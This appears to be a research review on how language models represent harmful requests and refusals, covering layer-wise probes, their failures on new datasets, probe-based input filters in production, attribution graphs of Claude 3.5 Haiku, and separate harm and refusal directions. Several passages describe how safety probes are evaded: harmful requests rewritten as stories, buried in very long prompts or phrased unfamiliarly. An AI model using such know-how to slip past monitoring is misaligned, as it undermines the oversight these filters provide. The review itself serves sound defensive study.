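Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect in versions of Qwen3-8B that concealed a secret word. For six of the words, an NLA trained on layer 24 of 36 revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. It also detected concepts added at layer 12 more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. They then built an NLA that receives activations from layers 8 to 35 together, which was more sensitive to both the secret words and the added concepts. This version still leaves out roughly the first fifth of the model, and it describes all the layers in one text, so a reader can't tell which layer a claim came from.

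Token position also matters. In those models, explanations mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve similar models and found the word in explanations at only 14 to 27 percent of positions. An NLA applied to one arbitrary token could easily miss a category that the model represents at other tokens.

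A newer technique, the Jacobian lens, may help show at which layer categories appear. It estimates how small changes at a given layer carry through the rest of the model, and uses this estimate to read out concepts as individual words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version with a correction for early layers, but describe the results as preliminary. For the earliest layers, most of the evidence about categories still comes from probes.

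## How early can harmful requests be told from harmless ones, and by what cues?

A probe can often separate harmful requests from harmless ones after the first few layers of a model. Much of this early signal comes from the wording and form of the prompts. When harmful and harmless prompts share the same alarming words, probes are less accurate and work best on layers past the middle of the model. How well they work without those word cues matters to developers, some of whom have begun to use such probes to filter user inputs.

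### Four layer curves

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* that malicious questions can be told from normal ones within a model's first few layers. They combined three public sets of malicious questions and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write normal ones for comparison. They then trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to tell the two apart from the last token's activation at each layer, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance on the embeddings, about 80 percent after the first layer and above 95 percent a few layers later. Results were similar for base and chat models, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn the distinction in pre-training, before developers train them to refuse.

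The curve starts at chance because it is measured at the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the chat template and has the same embedding whatever the user wrote. Only attention can bring information about the request to that position, and one layer of it was enough.

How accuracy changes across layers also depends on the classifier. When Zhou and colleagues added jailbreaks as a third class, which puts chance at one third, the linear classifier scored 85 percent after the first layer of Llama-2-7B-chat but only 32 percent in one version of Mistral-7B. The small neural network scored 97 percent in both. The linear classifier may have done worse on Mistral because the model's early activations are small, so a fixed penalty on the classifier's weights restricts it more.

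Three later studies found a slower rise. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) probed harmful questions disguised by jailbreaks. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used seven public safety datasets. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measured how strongly activations point in a direction associated with harm.

| Study | Texts | Measure | Result |
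|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Malicious questions, and normal ones written by chat models | Accuracy at the last token | About 80% after the first layer, over 95% a few layers later |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful questions inside jailbreaks | Accuracy of a linear probe | 76% in shallow layers, 93% in later ones |
| Jiao and colleagues | Prompts and replies from seven datasets | F1 of a linear probe on the average of all tokens | Peak of about 79% in the middle layers |
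| Mohammad and Bayazıt | A public mix of harmful and harmless prompts | Cosine similarity with a harm direction at the last token | Near zero until about layer 8 of 32, above 0.4 at the end |

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted a separate direction *v* at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and computed its cosine similarity with each prompt's activation:

$$p_\ell = \frac{h_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert \, \lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

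A cosine near zero means only that harmfulness makes up a small part of the activation. Suppose, as an invented example, that at layer 5 all harmful prompts have cosines between 0.015 and 0.025 and all harmless ones between −0.005 and 0.005. A classifier could separate the two groups perfectly, but both would look like zero on a scale that reaches 0.4. The rise after layer 8 shows that harmfulness takes up a growing share of the activation, but a classifier could already be highly accurate at much earlier layers.

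Mohammad and Bayazıt also trained classifiers on these projections. The classifier for Llama reached an F1 of 80 with only the first third of the layers, compared with 86 with all of them. A score of about 80 is weak evidence that a layer represents harm, because the classifier also reached 77 with random directions and 81 with activations from the first token, which carry no information about the rest of the prompt.

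The two studies also used different data. Zhou and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different sources, so the prompts also differed in style and topic. Zhang and colleagues used only prompts that wrap a harmful question in a jailbreak, which removes many of those differences. Their system contrasts successful attacks with failed ones, so the probe may partly have been predicting whether an attack would work.

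Jiao and colleagues averaged activations over the whole text. Averaging tends to favour early layers, but their curve for Qwen3-4B still peaked in the middle layers, which suggests that the labels in these datasets depend on more than single words. Combining selected activations from every layer raised F1 by another 8 points, so no single layer held all the useful information. In Llama-3.2-1B, just 571 of the 32,706 activations gave an F1 of 84.0, compared with 85.7 for all of them.

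The layer at which a harmful request can be told from a harmless one also depends on the type of harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt recorded the first layer at which each prompt's projection passed a threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was about layer 7 for jailbreaks, 9 for violence, 11 for hate speech and cyberattacks, 14 for direct harmful requests and 19 for social stereotypes.

Jailbreaks disguise their purpose, so it is odd that they can be detected at earlier layers than direct requests. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that jailbreaks reveal their intent step by step, which makes the signal rise steadily. But those steps follow one another in the text, and the model can use all of them at the last token from the first layer onwards. A simpler explanation is that many jailbreaks share a style, such as role-play, and that the early signal reflects this style.

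### What the early signal consists of

A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests at the first layer may be relying on vocabulary. No earlier layer has combined any tokens, so first-layer attention at the last token computes a weighted average of vectors that each depend on one token. The result is close to a weighted word count, and a probe could do well on it by detecting words such as "bomb", as a text-only baseline does.

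Wang and colleagues studied what such probes learn. Their main experiments probed the last token at the last layer of seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. On held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data, accuracy always exceeded 98 percent.

On new datasets, the probes missed most of the harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval detected 29 percent of the prompts in HarmBench and 42 percent of those in AdvBench, two other harmful sets. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions detected 7.5 and 15 percent, respectively. In Gemma-3-27B, the ForbiddenQuestions probe detected none of the HarmBench prompts. The probes did much better on Dolly, a new set of harmless prompts, classifying 79 to 95 percent correctly across the seven models.

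Random guessing would have caught about half of the harmful prompts, so the probes had probably learned a misleading cue. A likely candidate is grammar, because the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of instructions, while the harmful ones were mostly questions. HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify their prompts as harmless. The Google DeepMind team that compared probes with SAE features found a similar flaw in its own data when a feature for question marks separated the classes.

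A fixed threshold also makes the failure look worse. A probe may still rank most harmful prompts above harmless ones but score all of them lower than in training, so nearly all the harmful ones fall below the threshold. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin that measured AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on new datasets than on familiar ones, a serious loss but far smaller than the drops in accuracy.

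Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in the harmful prompts with something innocuous while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm would classify the new prompts as harmless, but probes trained on the original datasets did so for only 8 to 37 percent of them. After GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, changing the phrasing but not the meaning, the probes classified between 83 and 100 percent as harmless.

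The test has weaknesses. GPT-4o had to choose replacements that resembled the original words in sound or form, and its instructions included "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money", so a language model might represent some of these prompts as misspelled versions of the harmful ones. Also, a probe that classified every unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would pass the paraphrase test, so a fairer version would include paraphrases of the harmful originals too. Still, the results are consistent with the failures on HarmBench and AdvBench, where harmful prompts in an unfamiliar form went undetected.

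Individual words also cause the probes to make errors. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and the probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of these as harmful.

Choosing another layer did not solve the problem. The table shows accuracy on new data, AdvBench, for probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval.

| Model | Familiar data: first, middle, last layer | New data: first, middle, last layer |
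|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94%, 100%, 100% | 24%, 38%, 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98%, 100%, 100% | 23%, 32%, 42% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97%, 100%, 100% | 33%, 46%, 43% |

Wang and colleagues take the similar failures as further evidence that probes learn superficial patterns at every depth. But probes on the middle and last layers outperform those on the first by 8 to 18 points on the new data, compared with 2 to 6 points on the familiar data. A plot of probe performance by layer on familiar data reaches its maximum almost at once and can hide most of what later layers add.

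The same three models did much better when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, correctly classifying between 96.5 and 99.8 percent of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and nearly all of those in Alpaca and Dolly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes do not detect this knowledge. The evidence for understanding is limited, because vocabulary alone distinguishes most harmful from harmless prompts in these four sets. Asking also changes the input, so a model may work out an answer it would not otherwise have computed.

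### When both classes use the same alarming words

XSTest also contains harmful counterparts to its harmless questions, such as how to kill a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used these contrasts to train probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each test held out one type of harmless question and its harmful counterparts, so the probe had to judge a kind of contrast absent from its training data. The alarming words appeared in both harmless and harmful questions.

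The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. This is good evidence that activations carry information about harm beyond individual words. The best layers for separating the classes were typically 55 to 85 percent of the way through the model, far later than where Zhou and colleagues' curve levelled off. Useful information may appear before the best layer, but the contrast suggests that separating two uses of "kill" takes more processing than detecting the word.

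The advantage over the text-only classifier shrank when Tsatsos tested the same probes on OR-Bench, an independent dataset. OR-Bench contains toxic prompts and prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation judged safe. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the classifier. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 0.03.

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, although some of the labels may be debatable. The probes seem to respond partly to actual harm and partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

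Tsatsos also confirmed that thresholds transfer badly between datasets. A threshold that caught 90 percent of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The probes transferred much better between related models. Tsatsos applied each one unchanged to an instruction-tuned version of its base model and to a version trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The direction that separates the classes had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees during this further training, but AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. This supports Zhou and colleagues' view that the distinction forms in pre-training, and it does so on prompts where vocabulary is a much weaker guide to harmfulness.

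Models judge harm well when asked to, so prompting for that judgment first might improve a probe. David and Fomin added an instruction after the user's message telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They read the activation at the end of that instruction, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, then discarded the instruction so it could not affect the reply. They tested on each of 13 datasets in turn, using probes trained on the other 12.

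The instruction raised average AUROC on new data by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 points in Gemma-4-12B. It added only 0.6 points in Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already close to its maximum. The gain was much larger on some datasets, such as HarmBench, where AUROC in Llama rose from 81 to 91.

The instruction helped almost as much when it didn't mention harm. Asking the model to sort inputs into classes called "A" and "B", without explaining either, added 3.6 points in Llama and 2.7 in Gemma, so the improvement can't come mainly from telling the model which category to look for. An irrelevant sentence about the ocean added 1.3 points in Gemma but didn't help in Llama. David and Fomin found that in Gemma the instruction made the directions for different datasets more alike, so a probe trained on some datasets worked better on the others. They do not claim that their probes detect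 harmfulness itself.

### Probes as input filters

Google has put probes of this kind into versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerned requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes in that study read one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running such a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for a language model to judge the prompt, because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

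Cyberattacks are a hard case because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The training data therefore included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known breach worked. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the request. The first three rows show false alarms and the others missed attacks.

| Type of input | Linear probe, average of all tokens | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
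|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11% | 10% | 6.7% | 14% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | 14% | 10% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99% | 88% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn into attacks | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 70% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
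| Attacks rewritten as stories | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |

The simple linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts, which surround a short request with up to a million tokens of computer code. The probe averages across all tokens, so a 20-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one part in 45,000. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the many other tokens still outweighed the attack.

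The selected probe looks at ten neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. For each of its attention heads, the score is

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where *v*~j~ is the probe's score for token *j* and α~j~ is the weight it gives that token. A short attack can now dominate its own stretch of text, however long the rest of the prompt is. Looking for the single highest-scoring token would be simpler, but in a million tokens some harmless one is likely to score high. One such probe raised false alarms on 7.8 percent of the long harmless prompts, and a version with more heads did so on 82 percent.

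Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3 percent of the attacks in long prompts, but training it took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues got far fewer false alarms on prompts that resemble attacks than Tsatsos did on prompts that sound harmful. The two sets are not directly comparable, but training on harmless lookalikes probably helped. The linear probe that Google DeepMind had earlier compared with SAE features was also trained on such lookalikes, and it still performed well on new datasets. The failures Wang and colleagues found may therefore be due as much to the training data as to linear probes in general. Appearance still affected the selected probe, which flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests.

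When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make false alarms outnumber real attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a false alarm rate of 0.7 percent would produce about 70 false alarms for every real attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set the threshold.

In a combined system, the probe decides the clear cases alone and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8 percent of requests passed on, this system had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the gains in accuracy are less certain than the savings.

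Anthropic tested a similar arrangement in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), where a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly as robust to attacks as separate classifiers built from smaller models. The probe judged exchanges between user and model, not just the user's input. The probe and a separate classifier also had less overlap in their mistakes than two separate classifiers did, so pairing a probe with a classifier catches more than pairing two classifiers.

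Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to a filter. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, 42 percent of them got past the selected probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could judge the full meaning of each story, missed half as many.

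## How does recognising harm lead to a refusal?

A probe can detect harm in a model's activations without showing what the model does with that information. To trace the steps from a harmful request to a refusal, researchers need to know which parts of the model influence which others. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a way to map these influences on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the map, called an attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

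### How to build and read an attribution graph

To build such a map from interpretable parts, Ameisen and colleagues approximate the model's feed-forward blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like an SAE, it uses a large dictionary of features, but it predicts what the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream instead of reconstructing an activation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

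The procedure then goes like this:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the active features and the attention weights.
2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder's features. Keep the attention weights fixed at their recorded values, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original output. On this prompt, the resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original.
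3. Choose an output token and calculate how much the input tokens, active features and error terms contribute to it and to one another.
4. Remove everything that has little influence on the chosen token. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20 percent.
5. Label each remaining feature by reading texts that activate it, and group related features by hand.
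6. Suppress or strengthen a group in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

An arrow from a source *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*~s~ is the activation of the source and *w* is the strength of the connection between the two. A feature's total input is the sum of the arrows that lead to it, and a negative arrow means that the source inhibits the target.

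Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, a weaker shortcut that would be enough to produce the same answer. But when the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step matters.

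### A harmful request without alarming words

Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of the prompt "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Haiku will write an advertisement for either product alone. Because the danger comes from the combination, this prompt is a better test of recognising harm than one containing a word like "bomb".

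Haiku usually begins refusals with "I apologize", so "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the graph back from the word "I". Features for "bleach", "ammonia" and cleaning activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals, which activate more general features for harmful requests from a human. These activate features for situations where the assistant should refuse, which then activate features that promote "I" as the start of a refusal. Features that detect the conversation format also contribute.

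The graph also contains features for warning the user, but the features for the assistant and for refusal inhibit them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training the model to give a standard refusal created this inhibition, since a warning would otherwise be a suitable reply.

To test the graph, they removed three groups of features in turn.

| Features removed | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, followed later by a warning |
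| Harmful requests in general | A safety notice telling readers not to mix the two |
| Conversation between human and assistant | An immediate warning instead of the standard refusal |

The safety notice is the most informative result. Without the general features, Haiku still used the information that the mixture is dangerous when it replied, but it did not refuse. Representing a specific danger and classing the message as a harmful request therefore seem to be separate steps, and the standard refusal depends on both. The late warning in the first row appeared because the researchers did not remove the danger features from Haiku's own reply, where the words "bleach" and "ammonia" could activate them again.

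Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they ran these tests, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. But each row shows only one reply to one prompt.

### Where the general category comes from

Some of the transcoder's connections hold across prompts, so the researchers could look for the same pattern elsewhere. They also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. They worked backwards from a general harmful-request feature to features for particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in hacking. These specific features were mostly active in the kind of text used for pretraining, while the general ones were mostly active in conversations where a person asks for something harmful.

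This suggests that a model learns many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a new category, "harmful request", which triggers refusals. As further support, Lindsey and colleagues report that feature dictionaries built only from pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This is weak evidence, because pretraining text contains few refusals, so a dictionary built from it could lack refusal features even if the model has them.

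*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests this more directly by comparing the base and finished versions of OLMo-3-7B. A direction computed in the base model from the same contrast between requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction. This is about twice what a comparable random direction would reach, so pretraining leaves at most a faint precursor. The directions that separate moral from neutral texts changed much less, with a similarity of 0.757 between those before and after fine-tuning. Together with the finding that harm probes trained on base models still work on their fine-tuned versions, these results fit the account that models learn to recognise harm early and to refuse later.

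In Haiku, the general features often fire on the line breaks between the user's message and the word "Assistant", where the activations can already reflect the whole request. Haiku uses line breaks in a similar way when it writes poetry, representing on the line break before each line possible rhymes for the end of that line.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Haiku also sorts some questions by whether it is likely to know the answer. When asked in a conversation which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologises and says it has no record of such a person. Without the conversation format, it continues the text like a base model and makes up the answer that Batkin plays pickleball.

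The graphs suggest that declining is the default. Features for the assistant's role directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names add to their activity. Jordan's name activates "known answer" features, which inhibit both groups, so the model answers. The refusal in the bleach case has a different cause, although both kinds of reply can begin with "I apologize". That refusal starts only when features for a danger activate it.

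Interventions supported most of this account. For Batkin, strongly activating the known-answer features reduced the probability that the reply would begin with "I" from 99.7 percent to 9 percent, and "Chess" became the most likely answer at 51 percent. For Jordan, activating the can't-answer features raised the probability of an apology to 54 percent. But activating the unfamiliar-name features made no difference to the answer about Jordan, which contradicts the simplest reading of the graph. Most of the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, so the graph probably captures only part of the mechanism.

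When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's less famous authors, it said it didn't know. The known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them enough made Haiku decline to answer. It had apparently treated a familiar name as a sign that it knew the answer. A category can therefore affect the reply as the circuit predicts and still be a poor substitute for the distinction that matters, which here is whether the model knows the answer.

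### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, chosen because they revealed something interesting, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes. The bleach graph shows that Haiku has a path from recognising a specific danger to refusing, but not how many of its refusals follow that path.

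Fixing the attention weights leaves a large gap in the explanation, because a graph can then show that information moved from one token to another but not why attention moved it. In the bleach example, the graph can't fully explain how the model comes to relate two substances named in different places. The error terms also limit the explanation, since they influence the output but have no interpretation.

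The replacement model might also produce the same output as the original through a different mechanism. Without the error terms, it often produces a different output. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement using the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that excluded the easiest predictions. This is why interventions on the original model matter more than the graph.

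Graphs are poor at showing why something did not happen. In one case, Haiku began to comply with a harmful request before refusing, and the graph did not show why it had not refused sooner. The researchers formed a hypothesis by comparing this graph with others, and supported it by showing that strengthening a feature could make the model refuse immediately.

Other researchers can now check the method on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for building the graphs. The website Neuronpedia hosts interactive versions of them, and presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

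### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Older research looks for a single direction behind refusals instead of a chain of features. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) proposed one. To measure refusal with little computation, it added up the probabilities of the tokens that most often begin a refusal, such as "I". Researchers then often assumed that the same direction represents harmfulness. Lindsey and colleagues similarly suggested that it might represent harm in general more than refusal itself.

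Zhao and colleagues tested whether recognising harm is the same as refusing in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart in ordinary data because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. The informative cases are the models' mistakes, when they accept harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

They first averaged the activations for correctly handled instructions, giving one centre for refused harmful instructions and one for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which centre the mistakes were closer to. One version of the measure is

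$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where *h* is the activation for one instruction and each μ is a centre. A positive *s* means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful group. The answer depended on the token.

| Instruction | Closer group at the last token of the instruction | Closer group at the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
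| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, the activations group by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the template, they group by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, its activations sometimes still mark the request as harmful, but the refusal signal is weak.

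Zhao and colleagues also tried the other template tokens and the last few tokens of the instruction. Only the instruction's last token worked in all three models, correctly separating harmful requests the model had wrongly accepted from harmless ones it had wrongly refused. They used this signal to build a classifier, which performed about as well as Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, and was better at recognising wrongly refused requests as harmless.

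A result that depends so heavily on one token could reflect the token itself. For example, if harmful instructions end in a full stop more often than harmless ones, a direction fitted at that position may partly encode punctuation.

Zhao and colleagues raise a different objection to the result at the end of the template. The model may have misclassified the harmfulness of the instructions it handled wrongly. Its activations would then group by that incorrect classification, which would look the same as grouping by refusal. Deciding between these explanations requires an intervention.

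### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either one to the activations for harmless instructions made the models refuse them, so steering this way can't show what each direction represents.

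The *reply-inversion test* is designed so that judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to opposite words. It turns the request into a question about whether what the user wants, such as making a cake, could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

| Request | Without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
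| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" when subtracted | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm, while adding the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No". If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it would have changed the answer to "Certainly" for the cake and left the answer as "Certainly" for the bomb. The test also partly addresses the concern about final tokens, because a direction that encoded only punctuation would be unlikely to change the answers this way.

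One reader objected to the word "refusal". In this test, the reported refusal rate is the share of replies that say "No", but "No" answers the question, and someone who refuses would decline to answer it. The reader therefore doubted that the refusal direction was well named, since it hadn't produced a refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction usually does. In their view, it makes the model produce words with a negative or declining meaning, and the context determines which ones. They agreed that this may be shallower than a real decision to decline. If the prompt didn't ask for "Certainly" or "No", they expected steering to make the model sometimes decline and sometimes answer in the negative.

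Zhao and colleagues conclude from the cake example that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. But a direction that promotes "No" would produce that answer whatever the model's judgement was. The test is good evidence that the two directions differ, but much weaker evidence on whether the refusal direction affects the judgement.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated parts of this work on newer models, with mixed results. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the two directions were again nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it first appeared to reverse 23 percent, but it reversed none in a stricter test that used a random direction of equal size as a control. The evidence that the directions are separate is therefore stronger than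 the evidence that steering works. *HARC* (2026) also finds the two directions separable and proposes a training method that links them so that detecting harm leads to refusal more reliably.

Harmfulness and refusal may each involve more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between types of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. But a later paper, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into parts aligned with different categories and cites evidence that several independent directions can each mediate refusal. The several dozen refusal features in Haiku, which form loose groups by meaning, are consistent with this evidence.

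### What information the refusal uses

If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, some step must connect them. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether a refusal draws on everything the model represents about right and wrong or only on a narrower signal of harm.

The main experiment used 42 pairs of similar requests to OLMo-3-7B that lead to opposite moral judgements. Copying activations from one request to the other changes how far the model leans towards refusing and how far it leans towards disapproving. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activation along the *k* most important moral directions, and measured what share of the full effect remained.

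| Number of moral directions copied | Share of effect on moral judgement | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding more moral content kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying a single harm direction had about the same effect on refusal, at 33 percent. In this model, refusal seems to depend on a fairly simple harm signal and to be unaffected by much of the moral information the model uses when someone asks for its judgement. About three quarters of what affects refusal lies outside the moral directions.

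The evidence is suggestive at best. With 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo-3 also refuses only about 17 percent of the most severe requests whose harm lies in the user's intent, so the experiment measured movement along the refusal direction instead of refusals.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions transferred 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgement, so refusal in that model appears to use moral information broadly. The result for Qwen2.5-7B fell between those for the other two models and was inconclusive. Refusal may depend on different information in different models, even ones of similar size.

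In all four models, activations at the template token where the reply begins to take shape varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at tokens of the message itself. Only a small part of the variation in how the model represents the request reaches this position. That would help explain why Zhao and colleagues found refusal, and not harmfulness, represented at the end of the template.

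### One harm direction in six languages

Models often refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training data. They might fail to recognise the harm, or recognise it without acting on it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied this in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages, using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts translated into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

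In the middle of the model, the harm direction was nearly the same in every language. At layer 11 of 18, its average cosine similarity was 0.95 between two Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. A probe's accuracy at identifying the language fell from 99.6 percent at layer 1 to 40 percent at layer 11, then rose to 96 percent at the last layer. The six language versions contain the same prompts, so part of the similarity between harm directions could come from the prompts' shared subjects and not from harm in general.

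Kompella and Mahajan also found that refusal develops late and along a different direction from harm. The difference between the activations for refusals and for compliant replies was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and about six times as large at the last layer as at layer 11. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 for every token of the reply still made the model refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests it had otherwise answered, but only 4 percent of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13 percent of the harmful requests. Adding the harm direction in just one step had no lasting effect, because the change faded within about two layers. In this model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, harm seems to influence refusal over many tokens.

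The model's refusal rate varies between languages, as do the components that carry the harm signal near the output. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, or experts, and send each token through only a few. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts most strongly associated with harm in each language. Between English and the Indian languages, the share of all listed experts that appeared on both lists was 0.43 at layer 11 but 0.03 at the last layer, no more than chance.

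They conclude that the model detects harm equally in all languages and that the missing refusals result from a later step. The claim of equal detection goes too far, because the harm signal was clearly stronger in English. The average distance between harmful and harmless prompts was 37 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and probes were about seven percentage points more accurate in English. The signal in the other languages pointed in the same direction, but its weakness could account for some of the missing refusals.

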